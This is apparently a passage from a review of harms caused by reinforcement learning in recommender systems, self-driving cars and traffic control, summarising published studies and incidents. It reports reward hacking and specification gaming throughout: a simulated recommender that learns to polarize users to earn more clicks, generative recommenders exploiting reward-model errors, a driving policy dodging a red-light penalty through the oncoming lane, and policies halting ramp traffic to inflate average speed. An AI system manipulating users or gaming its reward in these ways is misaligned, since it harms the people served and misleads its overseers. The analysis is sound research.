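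Earlier work studied reward tampering, in which a program alters its own reward function. A recommender that shifts users' opinions instead changes its environment, while a click still earns the same reward. Some remedies for reward tampering fail here because they require that the hidden quantity have no effect on what the program observes next. For a recommender, that quantity is the user's interests, which affect the reactions it learns from. Another remedy would reward the recommender for what a fixed model of the user would have clicked on. That removes the incentive to change the real user, but a user who became interested in politics on their own would still get hardly any political articles.

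The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not that the resulting influence is bad. The same diagram describes a piano course that earns money when pupils return, since good lessons make pupils want more.

### What the simulated policy learned

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the argument on five simulated users. Each user received 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulator represents users by their probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing items. These start at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the "strong left" user and at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 for the centrist. Every click earns a reward of 1. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, the simulator multiplies that user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a ceiling of 0.75. Left-wing items have the same effect on right-wing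 users' probability of clicking on right-wing items.

The program learned a value function with Q-learning, a standard method, and had no information about this rule. The researchers then ran the finished policy 10,000 times on each user. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing items for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing items, although these got few clicks. For the remaining half it showed mostly left-wing items, which the user was now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it followed the same strategy with users whose starting probabilities had not occurred in training.

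Some arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose that each right-wing item raises the strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing items by 20 percent. Thirty left-wing items in a row would earn $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks on average. Four right-wing items bring the probability up to the ceiling, and the session then earns

$$4 \times 0.1 + 26 \times 0.75 = 19.9.$$

In this simulation, the best policy polarizes users because the designers' rule makes polarization increase the program's reward. The centrist was not manipulated because the rule does not apply to centrists. The simulated users also never get annoyed and leave. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization, but they describe their version as greatly simplified. They also chose a form of Q-learning that provably converges to the best policy, a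 guarantee that the neural networks in commercial systems lack. The designers did not build in the three-phase strategy, which the program learned from clicks alone.

They also compared the policy with a crude alternative that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks to the source with the most clicks per item. The alternative earned similar rewards, which they take as a sign that a recommender could do about as well without tampering. But the alternative also polarizes left-wing users by accident, which weakens the comparison. Its ten random picks include more than three right-wing items on average, and with the 20 percent figure, three such items raise the click probability from 0.4 to 0.69.

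### Measuring how far a policy moves its users

If a company could predict how a new recommender would change its users, it could reject or retrain the recommender before release. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to make such predictions and tested it on simulated users.

Each user's preferences are represented by a direction on a circle, as is each item, and a user values an item more the closer the two directions are. All users start near 130 degrees. They choose partly at random, but the designers made their choices more predictable when their preferences are around 80 degrees, and most predictable around 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from users whose choices are more predictable. Users also drift toward tastes that they expect future recommendations to satisfy.

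An RL policy that maximized long-run engagement drove users away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. A myopic policy, which maximized only engagement from the next choice, had the same effect to a lesser degree.

To score such movements, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", meaning ways for preferences to develop that they trust not to be particularly problematic. They use two references. One is no change at all. The other is the drift that occurs under a recommender that picks items at random, which they call the natural shift. The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

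$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the chosen item, $u_t$ the user's preferences at that moment, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the preferences the user would have had under the safe shift. A large distance means that the recommendations please the person the user has become but would not have pleased the person the user would otherwise have been. A penalized policy loses reward for this distance.

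| Policy | Engagement | Same choices valued by starting preferences | Same choices valued by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| RL, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary RL had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing things that their earlier selves would, on balance, have found worthless. The penalty reversed this, but penalized training rewards all three columns equally, so good scores in the last two are to be expected. Engagement under penalized RL was about 30 percent lower than under ordinary RL, a loss the paper calls slight. It was also lower than under the plain myopic policy, which a company could run without any of this machinery.

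A real company can't observe its users' preferences, so the more useful result comes from a model that Carroll and colleagues trained to predict them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each. They built into the model how preferences lead to choices, but not how preferences change. When tested on the simulated users themselves, a penalized policy trained against this model scored 15.52 on the sum of the three measures, almost as high as the 16.05 of a policy trained on those users directly.

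The model was less reliable for detecting whether a given policy was harmful. It predicted a total of 7.17 for an unpenalized RL policy trained against it, but the true total was 3.36. Its estimate of the value of this policy's recommendations under natural preferences was +1.48, but the true value was −1.83. The model still ranked the penalized policy higher, so it could help a company choose between two candidates, but a company that released any policy with a positive score would have released the harmful one.

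Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setup in which RL's incentive to manipulate would lead to manipulation, and that real settings need not have this property. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much preference manipulation occurs in practice.

### Which changes would users object to?

Any recommender influences its users, even one that sorts by date or picks at random, because people can only develop a taste for things they come across. A change in someone's preferences is therefore not a good objection to a recommender by itself. Suppose one person starts watching cooking videos, learns to cook and is glad of it, while another starts watching gambling streams and wishes the habit would stop. Their click records may look the same, and a measure of distance from starting preferences would penalize both changes. The two cases differ in the users' *meta-preferences*,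 their preferences about their own preferences.

This reply doesn't refute the causal argument, but it limits what follows from it. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition can show that a policy uses its influence on people, but showing that the influence wrongs them requires the users' own view. Carroll and colleagues describe an ideal reference that comes close to including that view, namely the preferences a person would develop with access to all content and full control over the process. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues substituted random recommendations, which serve no aim but don't show what users want to become.

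An alternative is to ask people directly which changes to their preferences they want. These meta-preferences can change too, so a person drawn into a new obsession may endorse it afterwards. Asking both before and after the change would at least reveal cases where the answers disagree. Until someone does this, penalizing departures from safe shifts is a cautious default, though it will also block some changes people would welcome.

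### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-documented early deployment, a policy that nominated YouTube videos from a catalog of millions. It was one of many nominators, and a separate model ranked the nominated videos before users saw them. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes an action more probable in proportion to the return that followed it. In this system, the return was the sum of rewards for user activity over the next 4 to 10 hours.

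The policy learned from logs of what earlier versions and other recommenders had shown. A video that the old system showed often has collected many clicks, so a learner that doesn't correct for how often each video was shown promotes it further. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old system shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the learner ends up choosing each item with a probability proportional to its reward times its frequency in the log. The best item then gets 4.5 percent of the recommendations, and the average reward is 5.5, no better than picking at random.

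The off-policy correction multiplies each logged example by its importance ratio. In the ten-item example, this leads to the best item every time. The ratio requires the logging policy's probabilities, which YouTube could not record, partly because the team did not control many of the other recommenders. A second part of the network therefore learned to estimate those probabilities. In a live test, the correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the old model's favorites. Watch time did not change significantly, and the number of videos viewed rose by 0.53 percent.

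A policy corrected in this way learns to find the single best item, although YouTube shows a whole page. In another simulation, one item earned 10, a second earned 9 and eight others earned 1, and the policy had to fill two places. It collapsed onto the top item and put almost no probability on the nearly equal runner-up. The remedy, the top-K correction, starts from the probability that an item appears at least once in $K$ draws, $1-(1-\pi)^K$, and multiplies each update by

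$$K(1-\pi)^{K-1}.$$

With $K=16$, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with a probability near zero, 3.3 at 10 percent, and 0.08 at 30 percent. At 30 percent, the video has a 99.7 percent chance of appearing among the draws, so the policy stops promoting it and leaves room for others. In the two-place simulation, Rawat estimates from the published chart that the resulting split is roughly 0.6 to 0.4. On YouTube, the top-K correction raised watch time by 0.85 percent, while the number of videos viewed fell by 0.16 percent.

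In another live test, changing one setting reduced watch time by 0.52 percent. Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the importance ratio from $e^3$ (about 20) to $e^5$ (about 148), so a single logged recommendation of a rarely shown video could count up to about 148 times. They suggest that the policy may have overfitted to a few logged recommendations that happened to earn a high reward.

Chen and colleagues took some care over users' experience, rejecting purely random exploration because it would probably have led to inappropriate recommendations. Instead, they sampled from videos the policy already rated highly. But although they looked at "various online metrics", they report only watch time and the number of videos viewed, with no survey of satisfaction, measure of video quality or count of harmful recommendations. The team took it as a sign of greater enjoyment when people watched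 more videos in about the same time, but also counted it as an improvement when people watched slightly fewer videos for longer. YouTube may have had safeguards elsewhere, for example in the ranking model, but the published tests can't show whether the new policy made recommendations worse in ways that engagement metrics don't capture.

Two features of this design probably limited what the policy could learn about changing its users. It received no reward for effects that took longer than a few hours to appear. The correction also covered only the current recommendation, so training credited each video with what followed under the old recommenders. Polarizing people now for more reward later would have appeared to work only if the old recommenders were already gaining reward this way. That protection weakens as a policy generates more of its own training data. The method in *Session-Level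 Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) weakens it further by multiplying the ratios over several consecutive steps, which gives a policy credit for sequences of its own choices, whether useful or manipulative.

### Generative recommenders

Newer recommenders generate an item's code piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes such a system at the short-video company Kuaishou, where it handled about a quarter of the requests in the two main feeds. Each video's code has three parts, each with 8,192 possible values. That allows about 550 billion codes for a catalog of billions of videos, so most codes don't correspond to any video.

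OneRec first learns to imitate past viewing and is then trained with RL. During RL, it generates a group of candidates for a user, and each is scored by a reward model, a network trained to predict users' reactions. The update raises the probability of candidates that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest.

After RL, more than half of the codes that OneRec generated matched no video. According to the team, lowering the probability of a poor candidate shifts most of the probability to the candidate that is already most probable. Many valid codes then become as improbable as invalid ones, and the model can no longer distinguish the two. The team added a reward for valid codes. When the reward applied only to the five most probable of 128 candidates, the model soon produced valid codes among those five, but validity across all 128 rose and then fell. When it applied to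 five candidates picked at random, overall validity reached 95 percent and watch time rose by 0.30 percent. An invalid code wastes computation but can't harm a viewer, because there is no video to show.

RL also exploited errors in the reward models. In one OneRec experiment, training on the policy's own latest output instead of the original model's raised the predicted reward by 5.6 percent, but time spent in the app by only 0.04 percent. The team attributes the gap to "slight reward hacking", caused by a poorly defined reward.

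Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRec*, found a clearer case at the online retailer JD, where their policy learned to generate valid product codes that scored well with the reward model but had little to do with the user. They added a gate that sets the reward to zero unless a product passes a minimum test of relevance. Without the gate, RL raised the reward score but lowered the share of cases in which the user's actual next product was among the policy's 50 suggestions, from 71.9 to 70.2 percent. With the gate, the share was 74.4 percent. A further training term kept the policy close to what users clicked on and bought. Invalid codes made up 4.96 percent of the output before RL, 6.03 percent after RL without this term and 2.68 percent with it.

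Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, examined why such reward models mislead. JD's reward model had learned from products that users had been shown, so it was unreliable on rarely shown ones and could score a popular but wrong product above the right one. Reordering the generator's 128 candidates by reward score barely changed the right product's average position, from 35.6 to 35.9. It did help in the third of cases where the generator had ranked the right product low, moving it from position 77 to 46. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the RL update only where the generator is unsure and the reward model clearly separates the right product from irrelevant ones, which was true in about 13 percent of cases. In a live test, this version increased views of product pages by 0.43 percent.

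Kuaishou tried to avoid the problem by using real reactions as the reward. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), a video earns a positive score if the user watched it long enough compared with videos of similar length in their history, and a negative score if they marked it as disliked. In the main app, a version trained only on recommendations from the older system raised watch time by 1.05 percent but lowered comments by 5.0 percent and shares by 2.2 percent. A version also trained on OneRec's own recommendations raised watch time by 0.65 percent, comments by 6.4 percent and shares by 3.4 percent.

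According to the team, real feedback avoids reward hacking. It does remove one kind, since the policy can no longer exploit a reward model's mistakes. But long viewing is still not the same as what is good for the viewer, and real feedback may make this problem worse. With a reward model that stays fixed during training, the policy gets no extra reward for changing people's habits, whereas with real people it is rewarded when those changes lead them to watch more.

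The tampering argument still applies only weakly to these systems. The RL step in OneRec, OneRec-V2 and GenRec scores each recommended item separately by the user's predicted or actual response to it, and the reward does not include the user's later behavior. In this respect the systems resemble Carroll and colleagues' myopic policy, which also shifted users' preferences, but less than the long-horizon policy did.

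### Harm from engagement ranking and harm from RL

A recommender that ranks by predicted clicks can promote sensational or addictive content without any RL. Carroll and colleagues cite earlier research in which changing what people were shown altered their behavior, mood, beliefs and preferences. These findings show that content influences people, but to attribute harm to RL, one has to compare the same system with and without it.

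Kuaishou published a few comparisons of its recommender with and without RL. In experiments that rewarded only the predicted chance that a user would view a video, people watched for longer but viewed fewer videos than under the older system. With 32 candidates per request, RL increased the drop in videos viewed from 4.2 to 9.9 percent. With 512 candidates, RL reduced the drop from 15.5 to 13.9 percent. Much of the change came from the new recommendation generator itself. With a broader reward that the team adopted later, adding RL raised both watch time and the number of videos viewed.

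The *OneRec Technical Report* describes a more worrying effect. Without filters, OneRec showed users considerably more material from viral content farms, which mostly repackage other people's videos. The team compared OneRec only as a whole with the older system, so the cause could be the generator, RL or both. The team then used RL to reduce the problem by lowering the reward for such videos once their share passed a set limit. This cut their exposure by 9.6 percent while watch time held steady.

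The business objective can also steer a recommender without RL. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) applies the reward only when the model generates suggestions, without changing its training. On data from Kuaishou's live-streaming service, both this method and RL shifted the suggestions toward business goals. Business goals also influence which version a company releases. A seven-day test of *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) at Kwai Brazil, part of Kuaishou, compared two designs on measures including time spent and the number of returning users. If one design had kept people coming back by changing their tastes, that would have improved its results in this test, however it was trained.

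JD's generative model achieved most of its gains without RL. In a month-long live test, the version trained only by imitation raised clicks by 8.5 percent and purchases by 7.3 percent over the existing system. Adding RL increased those gains to 9.5 and 8.7 percent. Some of the engagement, and any side effects that come with it, would therefore remain if JD stopped using RL.

To measure RL's own effect on preferences, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a long-horizon or a myopic policy, with the same videos and the same kind of reward. They would also have to ask participants about their interests and which changes they welcome, because clicks alone can't show whether a person's tastes changed or the recommender got better at guessing them. *WatchLens* (Kim, 2026) provides part of what this experiment needs. It presents an open platform for live experiments with video recommenders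 that can vary one policy while holding the interface and the pool of videos constant. Its demonstration compares viewing behavior within sessions, but a study of preferences would have to run for much longer and keep each person on one policy throughout, because a taste acquired under one policy would carry over to the next.

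## What goes wrong when reinforcement learning drives a vehicle?

Trying unusual actions is more dangerous in a car than in a recommender, and RL needs far more driving experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, so developers train driving policies mostly in simulation. In these simulations, policies have swerved, ignored stop signs and driven in the oncoming lane to avoid a red-light penalty, often because the reward left something out. The robotaxi company Waymo trains its driving software partly with RL, but no public evidence links its incidents on the road to that training.

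### Where RL enters a driving system

A self-driving car has to detect what is around it, choose a path for the next few seconds, and steer and brake to follow that path. RL usually trains the part that chooses the path. In some newer *end-to-end* systems, one neural network turns camera images directly into a path, and RL then adjusts some or all of that network.

In the simplest kind of training, one simulated car learns among vehicles that replay recordings or follow fixed rules. In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive the other cars. A third approach first trains a policy to imitate human drivers, then adds RL. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the usual reason for adding RL, which is that imitation confines a policy to what the human drivers did, and matching their paths is only an indirect sign of driving well.

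This fine-tuning may change only a small part of the network. In *AXE* (2026), a report on an entry in a simulated driving challenge, the team froze all 48.3 million parameters of an imitation policy, then trained 0.54 million added parameters and a separate value network. Training penalized drift from the original policy's action probabilities. The policy could choose only among 8,192 paths from recorded driving, so RL could not create new maneuvers, but the policy could still choose a bad path. A filter removes risky paths, but it relies on the model's perception of the road, so a path toward an undetected obstacle can pass.

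Training an end-to-end network this way takes a lot of computation, because RL needs many steps and the simulator has to render new camera images at each one (*OPTED*, 2026). Many researchers avoid rendering images by giving the policy the exact positions of nearby vehicles instead. Others use a *world model*, a neural network that generates the images the cameras would record after each action. Both approaches make training differ from real driving, because exact positions leave out errors in detecting objects, and a policy trained in a world model can exploit that model's errors.

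### What crash rate would a reward accept?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the reward functions in 19 published studies and examined ten of them in detail. For the nine that allowed it, the researchers estimated the return for a car that reaches its destination, one that stays parked, and one that drives well until it crashes halfway. Almost anyone would rank the three in that order, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

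The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point per meter of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 for collision damage. With small additions for speed and a deduction of 2 for leaving the lane, a trip that ends in a crash halfway along a one-kilometer route earns 501 points. A safe trip earns 1,003 and staying parked earns 0. A policy that can avoid the crash therefore still earns more by doing so. But when the car can't drive safely, for example in thick fog, the best decision is to stay parked, and this reward favors driving until it crashes.

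For the two rewards that passed, Knox and colleagues asked how often a car could crash before the reward favored leaving it parked. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and parking when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where $G$ is the return of each kind of trip.

One of the two comes from a 2018 study by Isele and colleagues on crossing intersections. The car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed a trip of about 20 meters that takes four seconds, or 20 steps:

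- A successful trip earns $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$.
- A crash halfway earns $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$.
- A car that stays parked until the 20-second limit earns $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$.

The equation then gives

$$p = \frac{-1 + 10.1}{0.8 + 10.1} = 0.835,$$

or about five successful trips for every crash. Five trips of 20 meters and one of 10 come to roughly 110 meters. By this reward, a car that crashes every 110 meters is as good as one that never moves. To require at least 100,000 kilometers per crash on such short trips, the collision penalty would have to be about 9 million instead of 10.

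Even the stricter of the two rewards, from a system for driving through crowds, allowed one crash per 1.02 kilometers, about 2,000 times the rate Knox and colleagues estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

Designers have a reason to keep crash penalties small, because a policy that has just begun to learn crashes constantly, and a huge penalty may make never moving its best option. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives well, or raising the penalty to its proper value as the policy improves.

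The test evaluates a reward rather than the policies trained with it, and a poor reward can still produce a policy that rarely crashes. The calculations also depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and they omit the discounting that nearly all the studies used in training. One of the seven failing rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But the crash rates implied by the rewards are so far from any acceptable rate that other reasonable assumptions would hardly close the gap.

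Thirteen of the 19 studies also rewarded driving habits instead of results. One of them penalized lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. A reward tuned this way may work only in the situations the team tested. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that driving research still paid too little attention to reward design.

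### Imitation with a safety reward

Starting from human driving relieves the reward of much of its work. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, an early large-scale study from Waymo and Google, trained a policy on both goals at once:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

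The first term is the usual return. The second grows when the policy gives a high probability to what human drivers did in the recorded data $\mathcal{D}$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward mainly guides it in rare ones, where few human examples exist.

The reward covered only safety. It was zero while the car stayed at least a meter from other vehicles and at least a meter inside the edge of the road, and negative when it came closer to either. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model picked out the segments most likely to lead to a collision or near miss. The table gives results for policies trained on the hardest 10 percent of segments. A failure means the car hit something or left the road.

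| Training | Failures in hardest 1% of segments | Failures in all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation from recordings | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and RL | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest driving segments, the combination of RL and imitation learning failed 38 percent less often than the better method that used imitation alone. Over all segments it did no better, and it covered less distance. RL alone produced swerving and abrupt acceleration. In one example, the RL-only car slowed down in an intersection and another vehicle hit it from behind.

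Knox and colleagues' test helps to explain the lost distance. Under this reward, a parked car and a perfect trip both earn zero, so any risk of a crash makes driving worse than staying parked. This is the opposite of the fault in the CARLA reward. Only the imitation term gives the policy a reason to drive. Adding a small reward for progress made the car cover considerably more distance with little loss of safety, while a large one made it less safe.

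Lu and colleagues also categorized 40 simulator failures from the combined method and 40 from imitation. The combined policy drove off the road in 2 cases and clipped something in 8, compared with 8 and 16 for imitation. However, it collided 7 times after moving into another lane, which imitation never did. Simulated vehicles ran into its car in another 15 cases, compared with 6 for imitation. These vehicles replayed recorded traffic, so they could not brake when the policy's car went somewhere the human driver had not. Some of these crashes might not happen in real traffic, but the experiment can't show how many.

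### Self-play among simulated cars

Self-play lets the other cars react. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy at Apple without human driving data. A single network controlled up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians in each simulated world. The researchers gave each one different reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights and a few drove against traffic. The policy had no access to the other agents' weights and had to handle all of these behaviours.

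Training covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, in less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the stated cost of under $5 per million kilometers, the run cost less than $8,000. The eight maps contained only 136 kilometers of road in total, and the simulator varied them by stretching and mirroring.

In a long simulated test, the finished policy averaged more than 3 million kilometers, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometers for human drivers in the United States, but the two figures don't measure the same thing. In the simulated test, the same policy drove every vehicle, with all its reward weights set for safety and less random disturbance than in training. A real car has to share the road with people, who don't all drive the way the policy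 does.

The policy did worse among other kinds of drivers. It had 187 collisions in 44,097 test scenarios that began from scenes Waymo had recorded, with simple rules controlling the other cars. The researchers reviewed all of the collisions and blamed the policy for five. In 42 percent of the collisions, the simulation began with vehicles or people already overlapping, and in 56 percent the rule-driven cars caused an unavoidable crash, for example by swerving into the policy's car. But each scenario covered less than 100 meters, so even five avoidable collisions amount to at least one per 900 kilometers. The scenarios are harder than average driving because they include many merges, difficult turns and encounters with pedestrians, but the figure of 3 million kilometers still clearly depends on who else is on the road.

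In a second benchmark, nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers attributed none to its driving. A third of its infractions in CARLA were gridlocks caused by the simulator's own traffic, and another fifth involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road. The policy outscored earlier systems built specifically for each benchmark. The tests used no physical car, and the policy received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them in camera images. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say the policy would have to transfer to real vehicles before anyone could make claims about how it performs on them.

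A team at the University of Tartu in Estonia has since tried to build a similar policy for its own city. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes training on a detailed map of Tartu with smaller networks and much less experience. The team's better-documented policy, trained on 57 years of simulated driving, scored 29 on a standard set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Apple's.

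Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations. The training reward penalized the policy for touching a stop line while the light was red, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In 16 percent of the violations, the policy had driven around the line through the oncoming lane. Most of the others occurred because CARLA counts a violation when a car has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection as the light turns red, while the training reward did not. Apple's policy ran very few red lights although its reward was apparently much the same, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

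The policy also developed its own right-of-way rules. In 63 staged encounters, it drove both a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 percent of cases. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. Two copies of a policy can avoid collisions with any convention they share, but a human on the main road expects the car on the side road to wait. At crosswalks, the policy stopped for waiting pedestrians in 39 percent of cases and drove across in front of pedestrians who were already crossing in 15 percent.

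When Sisask and colleagues moved their early policies from one simulator to another, CARLA, the cars made no meaningful progress because they steered too much or too little. Randomly varying the car's response to steering and acceleration during training solved this, but the team still considers the collision rate too high for real roads.

Human data can make self-play driving policies drive more like people. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximize reward may behave unpredictably and coordinate badly with people, and it rewards self-play cars for resembling a model of human driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), policies trained on 100 maps without human data collided in 34.6 percent of tests among rule-driven cars. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data cut the rate to 22.4 percent, while adding three hours cut it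 to 25.5 percent. Training on 50,000 maps without human data cut it to 7.6 percent, so variety in the roads mattered at least as much as human data.

Self-play may not be necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) found that it had no consistent advantage over training a single car among recorded and rule-driven traffic.

### What companies have disclosed

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company uses RL in simulation to train its driving software, the Waymo Driver. A program called the Critic evaluates the driving and helps supply the rewards and penalties. Waymo then uses large "teacher" models to train smaller "student" models that can run in a car. A separate validation layer in the car checks each path the Driver proposes.

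According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The layer also uses AI, including techniques such as RL. Waymo presents the Critic as a safeguard against the Driver evaluating itself, but the Driver, the simulator and the Critic all come from the same underlying model. If that model represents a kind of roadwork incorrectly, the simulator may do the same, and the Critic may miss the resulting mistake. Waymo also tests on closed courses and public roads, which could reveal such an error.

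Neither of these accounts gives the reward function, so outsiders can't apply Knox and colleagues' test to it. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a world model for training driving policies, doesn't give its developers' reward function either. It lists rewards for safety, progress, comfort and staying centered in the lane, but these come from a published research method, and the paper states that they are not the developers' own settings. The developers report that the training process has run from start to finish and that their road testers noticed better driving, but they give no figures for the improvement on the road.

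The Chinese carmaker Xiaomi has published more about its tests. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), the company fine-tuned an end-to-end policy with RL inside a world model and compared it with other systems in 1,000 simulated scenes. It reports better safety and compliance with traffic rules at a competitive speed. The same world model apparently generated both the training and test scenes. If so, the test would miss any fault in the world model that the policy had learned to exploit. Nvidia went beyond simulation with *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model that reasons about a scene before choosing a path and is trained with RL at a later stage. Nvidia demonstrated that the model can drive a real car, but the demonstration doesn't measure how often it fails.

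The truck-automation company PlusAI (2026) uses self-play to train its policy to negotiate with other drivers. The planner proposes several paths, and a separate layer checks them for collisions before the truck follows one.

Public accounts show that RL has become an ordinary part of developing driving software, but they rarely reveal how much it changes the version deployed in cars. Researchers have also let learned policies set cars' speeds on public highways to smooth traffic, a much narrower task than driving.

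### Waymo's road record

Waymo's cars have the most extensive published safety record of any system described here. In December 2025, after well over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reported a more than tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers. By August 2026 the total had passed 200 million miles. Waymo made the comparison itself and did not explain the method in its post. The result reflects the whole system, including laser sensors, radar, detailed maps and the validation layer. RL's contribution is unknown because there is no figure for the same cars without RL.

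A low injury rate also doesn't measure mistakes that happen to hurt nobody. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, on Highway 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says the incidents near the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its injury statistics.

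California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11. It complained of "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused its freeway service in other states too. Safety problems had already halted its freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

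These facts fit several explanations. The sensors may have missed or misread the cones. The map may have shown an open lane, and the rest of the system may have relied on it too heavily. Training may have included too few closures of this type or rewarded progress too much. The validation layer may have lacked a rule for the situation. Three cars making the same mistake suggests a shared cause, but the cars share maps and perception software as well as a driving policy. Only some of these explanations involve RL, and neither the regulator nor the company has publicly linked the incidents to it.

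An investigator would need at least the following to establish a link:

1. recordings of what the sensors captured and what the software detected, to rule out a perception error
2. the paths the Driver considered, their scores, and the validation layer's response to the chosen one
3. the reward function, to calculate whether entering the closure would have scored well
4. the exact model in the car, and versions of it with the same imitation training but without RL
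5. the number of closures the cars had handled correctly, with each software version

With the fourth item, the investigator could replay the approach to the closure many times in simulation. If the model trained without RL also drove into the closure, RL would be an unlikely cause. If only the models trained with RL did so, over several training runs, that would be strong evidence that RL caused the fault. The comparison would have to include the teacher models, because a student trained without RL could still have copied the fault from a teacher trained with it.

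Such a finding would not show that RL makes the cars more dangerous overall, since the same training may prevent other crashes, as it did in the hardest segments of Lu and colleagues' simulations. Waymo would have to publish injury and closure-incursion rates per mile for software versions that differ only in their use of RL to show whether it makes the cars more dangerous overall.

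## What goes wrong when reinforcement learning manages traffic and ride-hailing fleets?

When a system that times traffic lights or assigns drivers to passengers works badly, people wait longer, some neighborhoods get worse service than others, or queues spread from one junction to the next, though crashes are seldom a direct result. Operators can easily miss these harms because they usually judge such systems by averages over thousands or millions of trips.

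Large policies have raised the average speed of traffic in simulation by keeping cars off a highway. Learned policies have also been used in the field, where they set speed limits and cruise controls on a highway in Tennessee and helped match drivers with riders at DiDi and Lyft. The reported averages mostly improved, but the share of requests that ended in a completed trip fell in two of the five cities where DiDi tested its policy.

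### Keeping cars off the highway

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on slightly wrong rewards and measured what happened as the policies became more capable. In one task, cars merged from an on-ramp onto a simulated highway. The policy controlled the acceleration of the automated cars, and the others followed a standard model of human driving.

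The true reward favored short commutes and gentle acceleration. The proxy reward, which the policy received in training, replaced commute time with the average speed of all cars. With small policy networks, the automated cars merged onto the highway, which slowed traffic there slightly. With larger networks, they stopped on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered them, no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the average commute became significantly longer because the people on the ramp were stuck.

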